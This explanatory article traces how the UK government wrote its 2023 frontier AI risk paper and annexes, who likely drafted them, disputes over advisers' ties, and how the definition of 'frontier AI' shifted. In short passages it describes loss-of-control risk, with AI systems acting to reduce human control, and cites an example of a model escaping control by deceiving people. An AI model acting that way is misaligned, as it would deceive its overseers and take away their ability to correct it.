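# How the UK government's 2023 frontier AI risk paper was written, and the evidence behind it

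## What was the paper, and what was it for?

The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) is a 45-page discussion paper on what the most advanced AI systems could do at the time, how they might improve and what harm they might cause. The government released it in late October 2023, a week before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, to inform the discussions there. "Frontier AI" here means, roughly, general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available, such as those behind ChatGPT. The paper ends with 279 numbered notes. Its drafters worked mainly from other people's findings, so its reliability depends on what they read, whom they asked and how accurately they reported what they learned.

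### What the government published

The UK government published the main paper together with two annexes. The main paper is 45 pages long, with about 25 pages of argument, a short glossary and 15 pages of notes. Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), covers the years to 2030 in more than 130 numbered paragraphs. Annex B, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, is only six pages long. The three documents came from different parts of government, and they differ in style and in how much of their evidence a reader can see.

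The landing page for the set on the UK government's website, *Frontier AI* (2023), gives 25 October 2023 as the date of first publication. The government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, has the same date at its foot, but its text gives the publication date as "today (Thursday 26 October)". Presumably the press office put the release online the evening before. On 26 October the prime minister presented the documents at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called the government's decision to publish its own analysis of the risks a "highly unusual step".

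On 28 April 2025 the government added Annex C, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, a report dated January 2024 from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence. It describes in detail five imagined futures for AI, ranging from one in which powerful but unpredictable open source models cause serious harm to one in which the technology disappoints its investors. Annex A had already presented five scenarios, and both documents draw on the same evidence and consultations. The published version of Annex C came after the summit, so it was not part of what the government put before delegates in October 2023.

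The web versions of the UK government's *Frontier AI* and *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* now also carry the April 2025 date, but the landing page's log records only the new annex and no revision to the existing text. The log had no later entry in January 2026, and the web version of Annex B still showed the April 2025 date in late June 2026. The PDF of the main paper did change at some point, but only trivially. The only difference between an older copy from the UK government and the current one is the link in note 41, which supports a mention of the program AutoGPT and now leads to a different AutoGPT website. The current file's identifier suggests that it was uploaded on 24 June 2026, but the title page is still dated October 2023.

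### The summit

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, attended by governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers. The UK government had published five objectives for it in September. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need to act on them, and the second was a process for international collaboration on safety. On the opening day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as meeting the aim of a shared understanding.

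The host wanted a text on risk before the summit because, Sunak argued in his speech, countries did not yet have a shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to work on them together without one. He wanted the summit to agree the first international statement on the nature of the risks. He also proposed a global panel of experts to publish a report on the state of AI science, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which seeks an international scientific consensus on the climate. No such panel existed for AI in October 2023, so the UK government supplied its own text. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, claimed in the government's press release that Britain was the first country to summarise these risks formally.

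Annex C's drafters at GO-Science later acknowledged that they had developed their scenarios quickly to inform the summit, and that they might therefore have missed some evidence or perspectives.

### The technical terms

A large language model, or LLM, is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to produce more text. The UK government describes this training in two phases. In pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of documents, repeatedly predicting the next word (strictly, the next "token", which may be only a piece of a word). Its predictions are random at first, but the training procedure improves them by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. By the end, the model is better than people at predicting the next word, and it has also acquired abilities such as translating and writing code. In fine-tuning, developers train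 the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to make it good at a particular task or to bring its behaviour closer to what they and their users want.

GO-Science distinguishes between several overlapping terms. A "foundation model" is one that developers train on a very large amount of data and can then adapt to many different tasks. "Generative AI" can create new content, whether text, images or sound. "Frontier AI" must be able to perform a wide variety of tasks and match the most advanced models. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, arguably fitted all three descriptions, as well as that of an LLM. The image generator DALL·E 3 is generative AI, but the main paper excludes it as "narrow" because it cannot perform a wide enough variety of tasks. Annex B covers generative AI, so its subject differs somewhat from the main paper's.

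The main paper uses "compute", or computing power, in two senses. In the glossary it means the processing hardware that runs AI models, while in the chapter on progress it means the number of operations a computer performs, usually while training a model. The second sense allows comparison between models, because one can count the operations that went into each. Pre-training takes up the vast majority of compute. According to the UK government, developing one of the most capable models in 2023 cost tens of millions of pounds, and people in the field expected the cost to reach hundreds of millions or even billions. Few organisations could pay that. A much larger number of smaller firms built products on the models those few had trained.

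The paper draws on preprints and system cards for evidence. A preprint is a research paper made public before peer review, in which other specialists check it for a journal or conference. AI researchers routinely publish this way, and in Annex A the UK government conceded that many of its references were "necessarily" preprints because the subject was moving so fast. A system card is a developer's own account of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The main paper cites two, both from OpenAI, for GPT-4 and for the version of GPT-4 that can read images. A system card can contain facts that nobody outside the company could have found out, but it is also an example of what Sunak called companies "marking their own homework".

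### How the main paper proceeds

The first chapter describes what frontier AI could do in late 2023, such as converse fluently, write working computer code, get good marks in school and undergraduate exams, and summarise long documents. It then covers AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a long series of actions without a person directing each one. To make an agent, a programmer wraps a language model in a "scaffold", software that prompts the model to write a plan and then carry it out step by step with tools such as a web browser. AutoGPT was the best-known example. Agents of that time failed at most tasks and often got stuck in loops. The chapter ends with the weaknesses of the models themselves, including giving false answers confidently, struggling with long tasks, and lacking information about the user's particular company or project.

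The second chapter is about the future. Its central claim is that models get better predictably as developers add compute and data and improve their algorithms, and that this would probably continue for several years. Developers can use formulas called "scaling laws" to estimate how well a model of a given size will predict the next word, and average scores across many tests also rise fairly smoothly. But neither can be used to predict which specific new abilities will appear, or when. The chapter ends with the prospect of general-purpose agents that outperform human experts at most economically valuable work, which the UK government treats as possible in the "not too distant future" but disputed.

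The third chapter, on risk, takes up about half of the argument. It opens with cross-cutting risk factors, which are conditions that could make many different harms more likely or more severe. Some are technical, such as that developers cannot test a model in every situation where it will be used, they understand little of how it works inside, and it is hard to track how people use it after release. Others are economic and institutional. Safety standards did not yet exist, companies racing one another had too little incentive to spend on safety, and a few firms might come to dominate the market.

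Only then do the drafters reach the harms, under three headings of roughly three pages each:

- Societal harms are those that may follow from ordinary use. The paper discusses the spread of unreliable information, disruption to jobs, and bias in the models' output.
- Misuse covers deliberate harm, by way of biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and disinformation.
- Loss of control could come about by two routes. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because it is cheaper or more effective, until taking them back becomes too costly. Or AI systems might themselves act to reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against countermeasures.

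This coverage is wider than the summit's main agenda. According to the UK government's press release, the summit would focus on misuse by non-state actors and on loss of control, with further sessions on matters such as bias and election disruption. The main paper gives societal harms their own heading, alongside misuse and loss of control.

### What Annex B is

Annex B was the basis for the government's headline about intelligence sources. Sunak described the annex as an assessment by the UK's intelligence communities, but it lists intelligence assessments as only one of its sources, along with research, expert insight and open material. It names no author, cites no references and does not cover military uses.

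Its overall judgement is that until 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing dangers than to create wholly new ones, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some. Digital threats such as fraud, hacking and impersonation came first, both in likelihood and in impact. What sets the annex apart from the other two documents is its verbal scale, which the UK government prints at the end of the web version and which ties each expression of likelihood to a range of percentages:

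| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Readers can use the scale to convert the annex's wording into probabilities. The annex rates it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025, meaning a chance of about 25 to 35%. It rates open source models as "highly unlikely" to overtake the leading commercial ones by the same date, meaning a chance of 10 to 20%. Readers can check these forecasts against what happened, but they can't check the reasoning behind them because the government did not release the evidence.

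Some of this language also appears in the main paper, where the chapter on misuse shares several sentences with Annex B almost word for word, with "frontier AI" in place of "generative AI". One is the warning that the technology will "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. In the annex, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%. The main paper's glossary has no entry for this probability scale, so someone who reads only the main paper can't know this.

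### The limits it set itself

According to a disclaimer on the first page, the paper does not represent government policy or the views of the eight outside experts who commented on a draft. But according to the introduction, the government "believes more research into AI risk is needed", and the paper will explain why. The subtitle makes the same case. The paper therefore argues for a position the government already held, though it does not commit the government to any particular law or rule.

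The drafters were open about this slant. They wrote that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks", while acknowledging that some experts thought certain risks were overstated. They also called it "by no means conclusive" and said they had left out many risks, including those from powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The paper covers benefits in a few paragraphs at the start. In the introduction, the UK government says the "overarching" danger is that the public might lose trust in AI and so permanently lose its benefits, but the paper has no chapter on this.

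The paper set out to collect evidence for risks, so it cannot serve as an estimate of how large those risks are, and the drafters did not offer it as one. They concluded that the risks need further research "regardless of likelihood". That conclusion needs little evidence, because a danger can deserve study as long as nobody has ruled it out. Many of the paper's claims about how fast AI was improving, or what it already allowed criminals to do, are much stronger than this conclusion requires and have to be judged by their own sources.

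## Which government bodies produced it?

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the main paper, and GO-Science wrote Annex A. The main paper is unsigned, and in its publications from around the summit the government did not say which DSIT team drafted it. This is an inference, but the most likely drafters are the staff preparing the summit, with some help from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new DSIT unit that employed most of the department's AI specialists.

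The UK government names the eight reviewers but no author on its publication page for the main paper, where it also gives a DSIT email address for requesting an accessible copy. The paper's acknowledgements thank only the reviewers. In its press release, the government credits Annex A to GO-Science but names no source for the other two documents. Some people at the time credited the wrong body. For example, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a round-up of scientists' comments for journalists, has a headline about a "GO Science discussion paper", which is correct only for the annex.

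British departments rarely name the officials who draft their documents, so the missing names aren't suspicious in themselves. But without them, readers can't check what the drafters knew about AI or whom they had worked for. By contrast, the UK government says that academics wrote the international report on AI safety that grew out of the summit, and that neither industry nor government influenced its content.

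### DSIT and the summit team

Sunak had created DSIT only in February 2023. It employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, but in June just one of them was a frontier AI researcher, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted a PhD to join in April and who advised Donelan, the technology secretary, on AI policy.

The department had a team of officials dedicated to the summit. Two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, ranked above them. Black was on leave from the civil service for a fellowship at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, and Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in people who want to start technology firms. Much of their work was diplomatic, and the UK government announced that in early September they were beginning discussions with other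 countries and some AI companies.

A week after the summit, Clifford and Emran Mian, the DSIT director general responsible for digital technologies, described the preparations to MPs (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Clifford, who had arrived at the department ten weeks earlier and was leaving that Friday, praised the civil servants in its AI policy directorate, who would carry on the work. When an MP asked whether officials had used AI to write the government's response on AI, Mian replied that "we" had not used it for any of the summit's products. His answer suggests that DSIT regarded those products as its own work, though he did not mention the discussion paper by name.

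### The Frontier AI Taskforce

The Taskforce began with a different purpose. The government announced it in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million, Computer Weekly reported. In a written statement to Parliament that September, Donelan said the money was for an expert group to help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI". In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair, a technology investor who had co-written an annual review of AI progress since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the unit would have the agility and delegated authority of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines.

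On 7 September the unit was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth said the new name reflected the seriousness of the risks from the most advanced models, and he now described the unit's mission as building a research team in government that could evaluate those risks. The unit remained part of DSIT. The department's most senior official was accountable for the unit's spending, and DSIT ministers answered for the unit in Parliament.

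Hogarth measured the research team's growth by adding up its members' years of experience in frontier AI. The total was 3 years in June, 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October. This is an odd measure, because one veteran counts for as much as several recent graduates, and it doesn't reveal how many people were available to work on anything. Some of the people are known, however:

- Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, agreed to become research director while keeping his university post.
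- David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme in the months before the summit.
- Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became director and led the civil servants.
- Jade Leung, who had led work at OpenAI on the governance of very advanced AI, joined in October.
- Rumman Chowdhury, who had helped lead a large public exercise in finding faults in AI models, came to work on social harms. Hogarth announced her recruitment and Leung's on 30 October, after the government had published the paper.

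By the end of October, the Taskforce also had 11 partner organisations, including RAND, a research institute, and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, joined the Taskforce on secondment to develop tests of models' social effects.

The Taskforce also had a seven-member advisory board. Three members were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both reviewed the main paper. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Clifford, the vice-chair. Hogarth presented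 Clifford's role in both the Taskforce and the summit as a sign of how closely the government was coordinating them.

The AI Council had advised the UK government since before the pandemic, but its members' terms were ending, and the government planned to replace them with a wider pool of experts. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that the government had disbanded a separate board, whose eight members had once expected to scrutinise how public bodies used algorithms.

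### Did the Taskforce write the main paper?

There are decent reasons to think that the Frontier AI Taskforce contributed. It had most of DSIT's technical staff, and the main paper makes many technical claims that a generalist would have struggled to write unaided. The Taskforce's plans for the summit also resembled the paper. Its second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) promised demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The main paper discusses harms under the first three headings, and the fourth topic is a major theme of its chapter on the future. However, the topics in both documents could have come from the summit's agenda.

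The main evidence against the Taskforce as lead author is that its chair, Hogarth, did not mention the discussion paper in either of his two 2023 progress reports. The reports cover hires, partners, a supercomputer and a recommended PhD thesis, and the second came out only five days after the paper. Given how much else he reported, Hogarth would surely have mentioned the paper if his team had written it, although a convention against claiming credit for departmental documents could also explain the omission.

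Hogarth (2024) later mentioned the paper in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report. He wrote that part of "our goal" for the summit had been to ground the discussion in evidence, and he credited the demonstrations to "our Frontier AI Taskforce" but the decision to publish the paper to "the UK government". The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published after the Taskforce had become that institute, credits the prime minister with publishing the analysis and does not list it among the institute's own products. Both passages are consistent with the paper belonging to the wider summit operation, with the Taskforce supporting it and perhaps helping with it.

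The evidence of a link with Annex B is firmer, because the two documents share sentences. One team must have had the other's text, or both worked from the same source. It is not known which team, if either, borrowed from the other.

None of this shows which individuals wrote the paper, and nobody appears to have publicly claimed to have written it. Drafts or emails released under the Freedom of Information Act could show who did, as could a former official's published CV.

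### The Government Office for Science

GO-Science is a separate office that supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet on science. Angela McLean took up that post in April 2023, and her office did the research for Annex A from that month until September.

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* thanks more than 50 experts in its introduction for their contributions, "often with unreasonable deadlines". It also refers to "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI, which suggests that GO-Science received the definition from elsewhere in government. The office did most of its research independently but apparently had to fit the result to terms that others had set for the summit.

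It is less clear whether the main paper drew on GO-Science's research. Its drafters would have had good reason to use it, since colleagues elsewhere in government had spent months reading the same literature.

### The timeline

The dates show how much more time GO-Science had.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | GO-Science starts its research; the government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce |
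| June | The government announces the summit; Hogarth becomes chair of the Taskforce |
| Late August | Clifford arrives at DSIT |
| 4 September | The government publishes five objectives for the summit |
| 7 September | The Taskforce changes its name and issues its first progress report |
| September | GO-Science finishes its research |
| 25 September | The government publishes the summit's scope |
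| 25 October | The government publishes the main paper with Annexes A and B |
| 30 October | The Taskforce issues its second progress report |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place |

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out which AI systems and risks the summit would cover. The main paper appeared 30 days later. In that time the drafters had to settle the text, give eight outside experts time to comment, respond to their comments and get the paper cleared for publication.

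Work on the paper may have begun before 25 September. Officials could have seen the need for it from the summit's objectives, published three weeks earlier, which would have given them about seven weeks. The longest plausible period is between four and five months, counting from the announcement of the summit in June, but there is no evidence that anyone was writing that early. GO-Science apologised for the rush in its own work, even though it had up to six months for the research alone.

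DSIT was also consulting the public during these weeks, but the consultation probably contributed little to the paper. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of the consultation, reports 24 events with businesses, academics, charities and others. It states that the conversations "build on" the recently published paper and would inform the government's future work, but it does not list the paper among the results. Some participants had asked for a synthesis of the world's evidence on AI risk, which is roughly what the drafters were attempting at the time.

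### The dispute about outside ties

Two days before the summit, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) accused the Taskforce of being open to undue influence from private interests. The research came from The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit and campaign group, which also published its own version. Both texts report the same investigation, so they can't corroborate each other.

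Some of the ties reported in The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) were commercial. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's Entrepreneur First. Since 2016, Google had given about $10 million to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio directed. Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, and DSIT did not respond when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company.

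Other ties were to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors fund much of the research on AI safety. Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders connected with the movement. The Citizens' itemised list doesn't show whether the grants went to him or to his laboratory, though Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" the money. Grants of that size usually pay for a research group.

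The Citizens argued that these connections explained why the summit focused on remote catastrophes and neglected present harms. Asking about the advisers' ties to companies and funders was reasonable, particularly as the government was relying on them for independent advice. But the investigation did not identify any decision that had changed because of an adviser's interests. It also left out the three security officials and the GP on the advisory board. Neither version mentions the main paper, which gives societal harms about as much space as misuse or loss of control.

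The government responded mainly by pointing to its procedures. The Taskforce had said in September that all its appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy. In an October press release, which The Citizens quoted, the government added that Hogarth and the department were responsible for identifying and dealing with any conflicts he had. DSIT did not respond when Byline Times asked what the policy meant in practice. Neither version of the investigation includes a reply from Clifford, Bengio, Christiano or Krueger.

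Clifford addressed some of the criticism in evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He rejected the charge of "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry had shaped public policy to its own advantage, arguing that the summit had asked very large companies, but not small ones, to accept safety testing. He also denied that the summit had left out bias, telling MPs that one demonstration had shown a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. His reply is fair on the summit's agenda, but it doesn't address the advisers' own interests, and the testing agreement was voluntary.

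The secondments are more relevant to the paper than the advisory board, because a person on secondment does the department's daily work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) confirms in its *Annual Report 2023* that it lent staff to DSIT during this period and wrote memos for British policymakers. GovAI is a non-profit research organisation, and its largest funder was Open Philanthropy. It describes the seconded staff's contribution only as "implementation capacity", which could mean anything from drafting a discussion paper to arranging meetings.

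## How was the definition of frontier AI settled, and does it work?

The main paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government had settled on this wording by 25 September 2023, a month before the paper came out, and most of it closely follows a definition that four AI companies had published in July. The one important change is that a model only has to equal the best existing models, whereas the companies' version required it to beat them. The government's definition is good enough for saying what a discussion paper is about, but it doesn't work well for deciding whether a particular model counts, and the drafters didn't keep to it themselves.

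### The versions of July 2023

The term "frontier AI" was only a few months old when the UK government wrote its paper. In May 2023, a preprint by Toby Shevlane and others, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, defined a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average capabilities of the best existing models, and differs from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition was presumably meant to exclude near-copies of models that people already understood. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* credits OpenAI with coining "frontier AI" in a white paper of 6 July 2023, but that white paper quotes the preprint's definition in a footnote, and most of its 24 authors were from outside OpenAI.

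*Frontier AI Regulation*, the July white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), instead defined frontier models by their potential danger, as "highly capable foundation models" that might have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon, and one that escapes human control by deceiving people. A model needs only the potential for such capabilities to qualify, because Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess the risks before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous. They didn't think any broadly capable model had yet reached this level, but they considered it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

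They left out narrow models, even very dangerous ones. They argued that someone who builds a system to find the most toxic molecules intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so more targeted rules would suit that case better.

The group didn't fully agree, and some authors preferred to define the frontier by the developer's aim, so that the term would cover any attempt to produce new and broad capabilities. A regulator could identify such attempts by checking whether a developer was using more compute than had gone into any model already in use. The regulator could then decide whether the rules applied to a model without first judging how dangerous it was. The British government later took the same side, since its definition doesn't mention danger either.

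Two of the white paper's 24 authors, Jade Leung and Divya Siddarth, later worked at the Frontier AI Taskforce, and a third, Sara Hooker, reviewed the main paper. Officials very probably knew the white paper well. But Leung joined only in October, after the government had published its own wording.

On 21 July, seven American companies made voluntary promises about safety. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as marking this frontier. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, described the target as general-purpose models, but the inclusion of DALL-E 2 suggests that a good enough image generator would also have qualified.

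A second set of promises, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023*, used a different threshold. It compares a new model with the most advanced one that the company itself has produced. A firm two years behind OpenAI would therefore have to test its next big model, even if that model was less capable than GPT-4. This neatly solves the problem of saying where the frontier lies, because a company knows which of its own models is best, but the British government didn't adopt it.

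The text closest to the British definition came from industry. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) announced a new body on 26 July, founded jointly with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The founders defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". They presumably meant models that were better than anything released before them. Read literally, the definition excludes every model on the market at the time, including GPT-4. It also excludes the founders from membership, which was open only to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models, because a deployed model is itself an existing model and so can't exceed all of them.

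### What the government changed

On 4 September, the UK government announced its objectives for the summit and promised to focus on "the most powerful AI systems", especially their potentially dangerous capabilities. It used the term "frontier AI" several times without defining it.

The UK government published the definition three weeks later, in the summit introduction of 25 September. It described frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that have a wide variety of uses and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Most of this wording had appeared in earlier documents. "Highly capable" is in the white paper, and the companies' announcement includes both "wide variety of tasks" and the comparison with the capabilities "present" in the most advanced models. "General-purpose" is an odd choice, because Anderljung and colleagues had avoided "general-purpose AI" to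 prevent confusion with the European Union's draft AI Act, which used the term differently.

The important new word, "match", brought GPT-4 and its closest rivals into the definition, so that a paper on frontier AI could describe systems people were using.

The summit introduction contained two versions of the definition from early on, one in the body and a longer one in the glossary. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the glossary version that autumn, in which frontier models are "most often foundation models" and can "then enable narrow use cases". That wording differs slightly from the main paper's, but the government did not trim the definition in October. Both versions appear in a PDF copy that the UK government issued in October 2023 and on the web page as it stood on 31 October. The government's log of updates to the document has entries for a list of attendees, a summary of events and a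 corrected date, but none for a change to the definition.

The main paper copies the version in the body, and its note for the definition cites the summit introduction. That document, from the same department, contains the same sentence and only a line of explanation, which says the wording "builds on a number of existing definitions" from civil society groups and companies. The government didn't name them. It also didn't explain in its summit documents why it had preferred "match or exceed" to "exceed", or why it had dropped the test of danger.

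There are some plausible reasons for the government's choice of definition, but they are guesses. If the definition had covered only models that "exceed" existing ones, the main paper's first chapter, on what frontier AI could do in late 2023, would have had nothing to describe. Critics had also complained in July that the companies' wording excluded existing products. And defining frontier AI by how dangerous it is would have obliged the government to say which models were dangerous, just before inviting their makers to a summit.

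The summit introduction also promised further work to identify where the frontier lay and where it might move. The main paper, published a month later, does no more towards this than name the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples.

The last change came at Bletchley Park on 1 November. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) places two kinds of system at the frontier: highly capable general-purpose models, "including foundation models", and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Only the narrow systems have to be potentially harmful to count. This almost reverses the scheme of the July white paper, which required general models to be potentially dangerous and excluded narrow ones however dangerous they were.

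The Declaration's sentence ends with the clause about matching or exceeding today's most advanced models, and the grammar leaves it unclear whether this also applies to narrow systems. If it does, a program for designing proteins would have to match the most advanced models to count as frontier AI, and it's hard to say on which tasks.

| Date in 2023 | Source | What a system must do to qualify | GPT-4, in 2023 | Dangerous narrow AI |
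|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | Be highly capable and possibly pose severe risks | Probably out | Out |
| 21 July | White House | Beat every model already released | Out | Probably out |
| 26 July | OpenAI and its three partners | Beat the most advanced existing models | Out | Out |
| 25 September and 25 October | UK government, summit introduction and main paper | Equal or beat the most advanced models | In | Out |
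| 1 November | UK government, text of the Declaration | Equal or beat them, or be narrow and potentially harmful | In | In |

### Where the drafters departed from it

Figure 1 of the main paper is a diagram of the summit's scope. It includes frontier AI and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, and excludes low-risk narrow systems and "sub-frontier foundation models". Just below the diagram, the UK government says that the paper doesn't cover powerful narrow systems like AlphaGo, AlphaFold or DALL·E 3. This doesn't strictly contradict the diagram, which shows the scope of the summit rather than the paper. But the definition refers readers to the diagram, and the only reason the drafters gave for leaving out one of the summit's two categories was the paper's "limited focus".

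The diagram also has a gap, because it sorts general models by how capable they are and narrow ones by how dangerous they are. An older general model that has been further trained to give good advice on handling pathogens is below the frontier and so out of scope, while a narrow tool with the same ability is in scope. Anderljung and colleagues had seen this problem, and their scheme counts a foundation model as frontier AI if somebody could adapt it to pose a severe risk in even one narrow field.

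The drafters do discuss narrow biological design tools in the chapter on misuse, and one of their two examples is AlphaFold2, a version of a system they had excluded by name in the introduction. They had a fair reason to include these tools, because a general model can operate them and make them easier for a novice to use, so the danger may come from using the two together. However, the definition doesn't cover combinations, because it applies to one model at a time.

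Other departures from the definition are harder to defend. The main paper's timeline of notable AI achievements in 2022 and 2023 includes a system that generates images and one that discovered new ways to multiply matrices. As evidence that organisations already hand decisions to AI systems with unintended aims, the paper cites recommendation and medical algorithms, which are narrow. Its list of worrying abilities in "current frontier AI systems" begins with a companion chatbot built on GPT-3, a 2020 model that was well behind GPT-4 in October 2023.

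These may all be fair examples of what AI can do, but using them as evidence about frontier AI assumes that what happened with a weaker or narrower system would also happen with a stronger, more general one. Sometimes that's reasonable. If people came to trust a chatbot running on GPT-3, they would probably trust a more fluent one at least as much. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for a faulty medical algorithm, whose errors may have causes that a language model doesn't share. The drafters seldom stated this assumption, so readers have to check which kind of system a finding is about.

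The main paper's glossary omits the words "highly capable general-purpose" from the definition. This changes little, because a model that can do a wide variety of tasks is general-purpose in any ordinary sense, and one that equals the best is presumably highly capable. But the omission makes it slightly less clear which "most advanced models" set the standard, since the most advanced model for predicting protein structures, for example, is narrow.

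In Annex A, GO-Science adopted the same definition and wrote throughout about "today's Frontier models". But in paragraph 26, it wrote that future systems will need better abilities than today's models to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", including better memory, planning and accuracy, more autonomy, a better grasp of the physical world and some capacity to improve themselves after release. This can't be right, because the definition only requires a model to match today's most advanced models, which those models necessarily do.

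The most likely explanation is that the sentence was left over from an earlier draft. GO-Science began its research in April 2023, months before the government published a definition. In paragraph 37, it says that most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across all kinds of tasks, require the same list of abilities. Its staff may at some point have used "frontier AI" for something closer to AGI, and then not corrected the sentence when the official definition came out.

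### Four models

Whether the definition works depends a good deal on the word "today". It could mean October 2023, when the government published the paper, or the day on which a reader applies the definition. The government seems to have intended the second. GO-Science wrote that "as of October 2023" the term mainly covered very large neural networks of a particular design, which implies that it might later cover something else. It also expected open source models to keep improving "behind the Frontier". But neither GO-Science nor the main paper stated outright which meaning was intended.

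| Model | "Today" is October 2023 | "Today" is December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Frontier | Not frontier |
| GPT-3.5 | Not frontier on a strict reading | Not frontier |
| AlphaFold | Not frontier: too narrow | Not frontier: too narrow |
| A leading open-weight model of 2026 | Frontier | Doubtful |

GPT-4 qualified as frontier AI because it was among the most advanced models in October 2023, and the definition included models that matched those. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023), published by the law firm Bristows the day before the summit, uses GPT-4 and PaLM 2 as the standard. From this, Bristows infers that the debate is about their successors. That would follow from the companies' "exceed", but not from "match or exceed", although it's a fair description of what worried many of the people going to Bletchley.

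By December 2026, GPT-4 is far behind the best models, so it no longer counts as frontier AI if the definition's threshold rises as models improve. But it can still give a criminal any help it could give in 2023, so falling below the threshold doesn't show that a model is harmless.

The government also never said how close a model must come to the most advanced ones to count as matching them, which makes GPT-3.5 hard to classify. The main paper reports that on calculus questions GPT-3.5 did worse than most people, while GPT-4 scored around the human median. On that evidence GPT-3.5 wasn't a match. Yet the drafters also give the models underlying ChatGPT as an example of frontier AI, and in October 2023 the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. Perhaps they meant the paid version with GPT-4, but their note cites OpenAI's launch announcement from 2022, months before GPT-4 was released. A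 model can also equal the best at writing and trail badly at mathematics, and the definition doesn't say whether it must keep up in everything, in most things or on average.

AlphaFold is the only model that both readings clearly exclude, because it can only do one kind of job. The definition is most stable for narrow models like this, but excluding a model doesn't establish whether it is dangerous.

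An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The leading ones of 2026 easily surpass GPT-4, so they are all frontier AI if the date is fixed at October 2023. So are a growing number of small, cheap models, and in a few more years the fixed reading would cover almost every general-purpose model in use. The leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so whether they count on the moving reading again depends on how close to the best a model must be.

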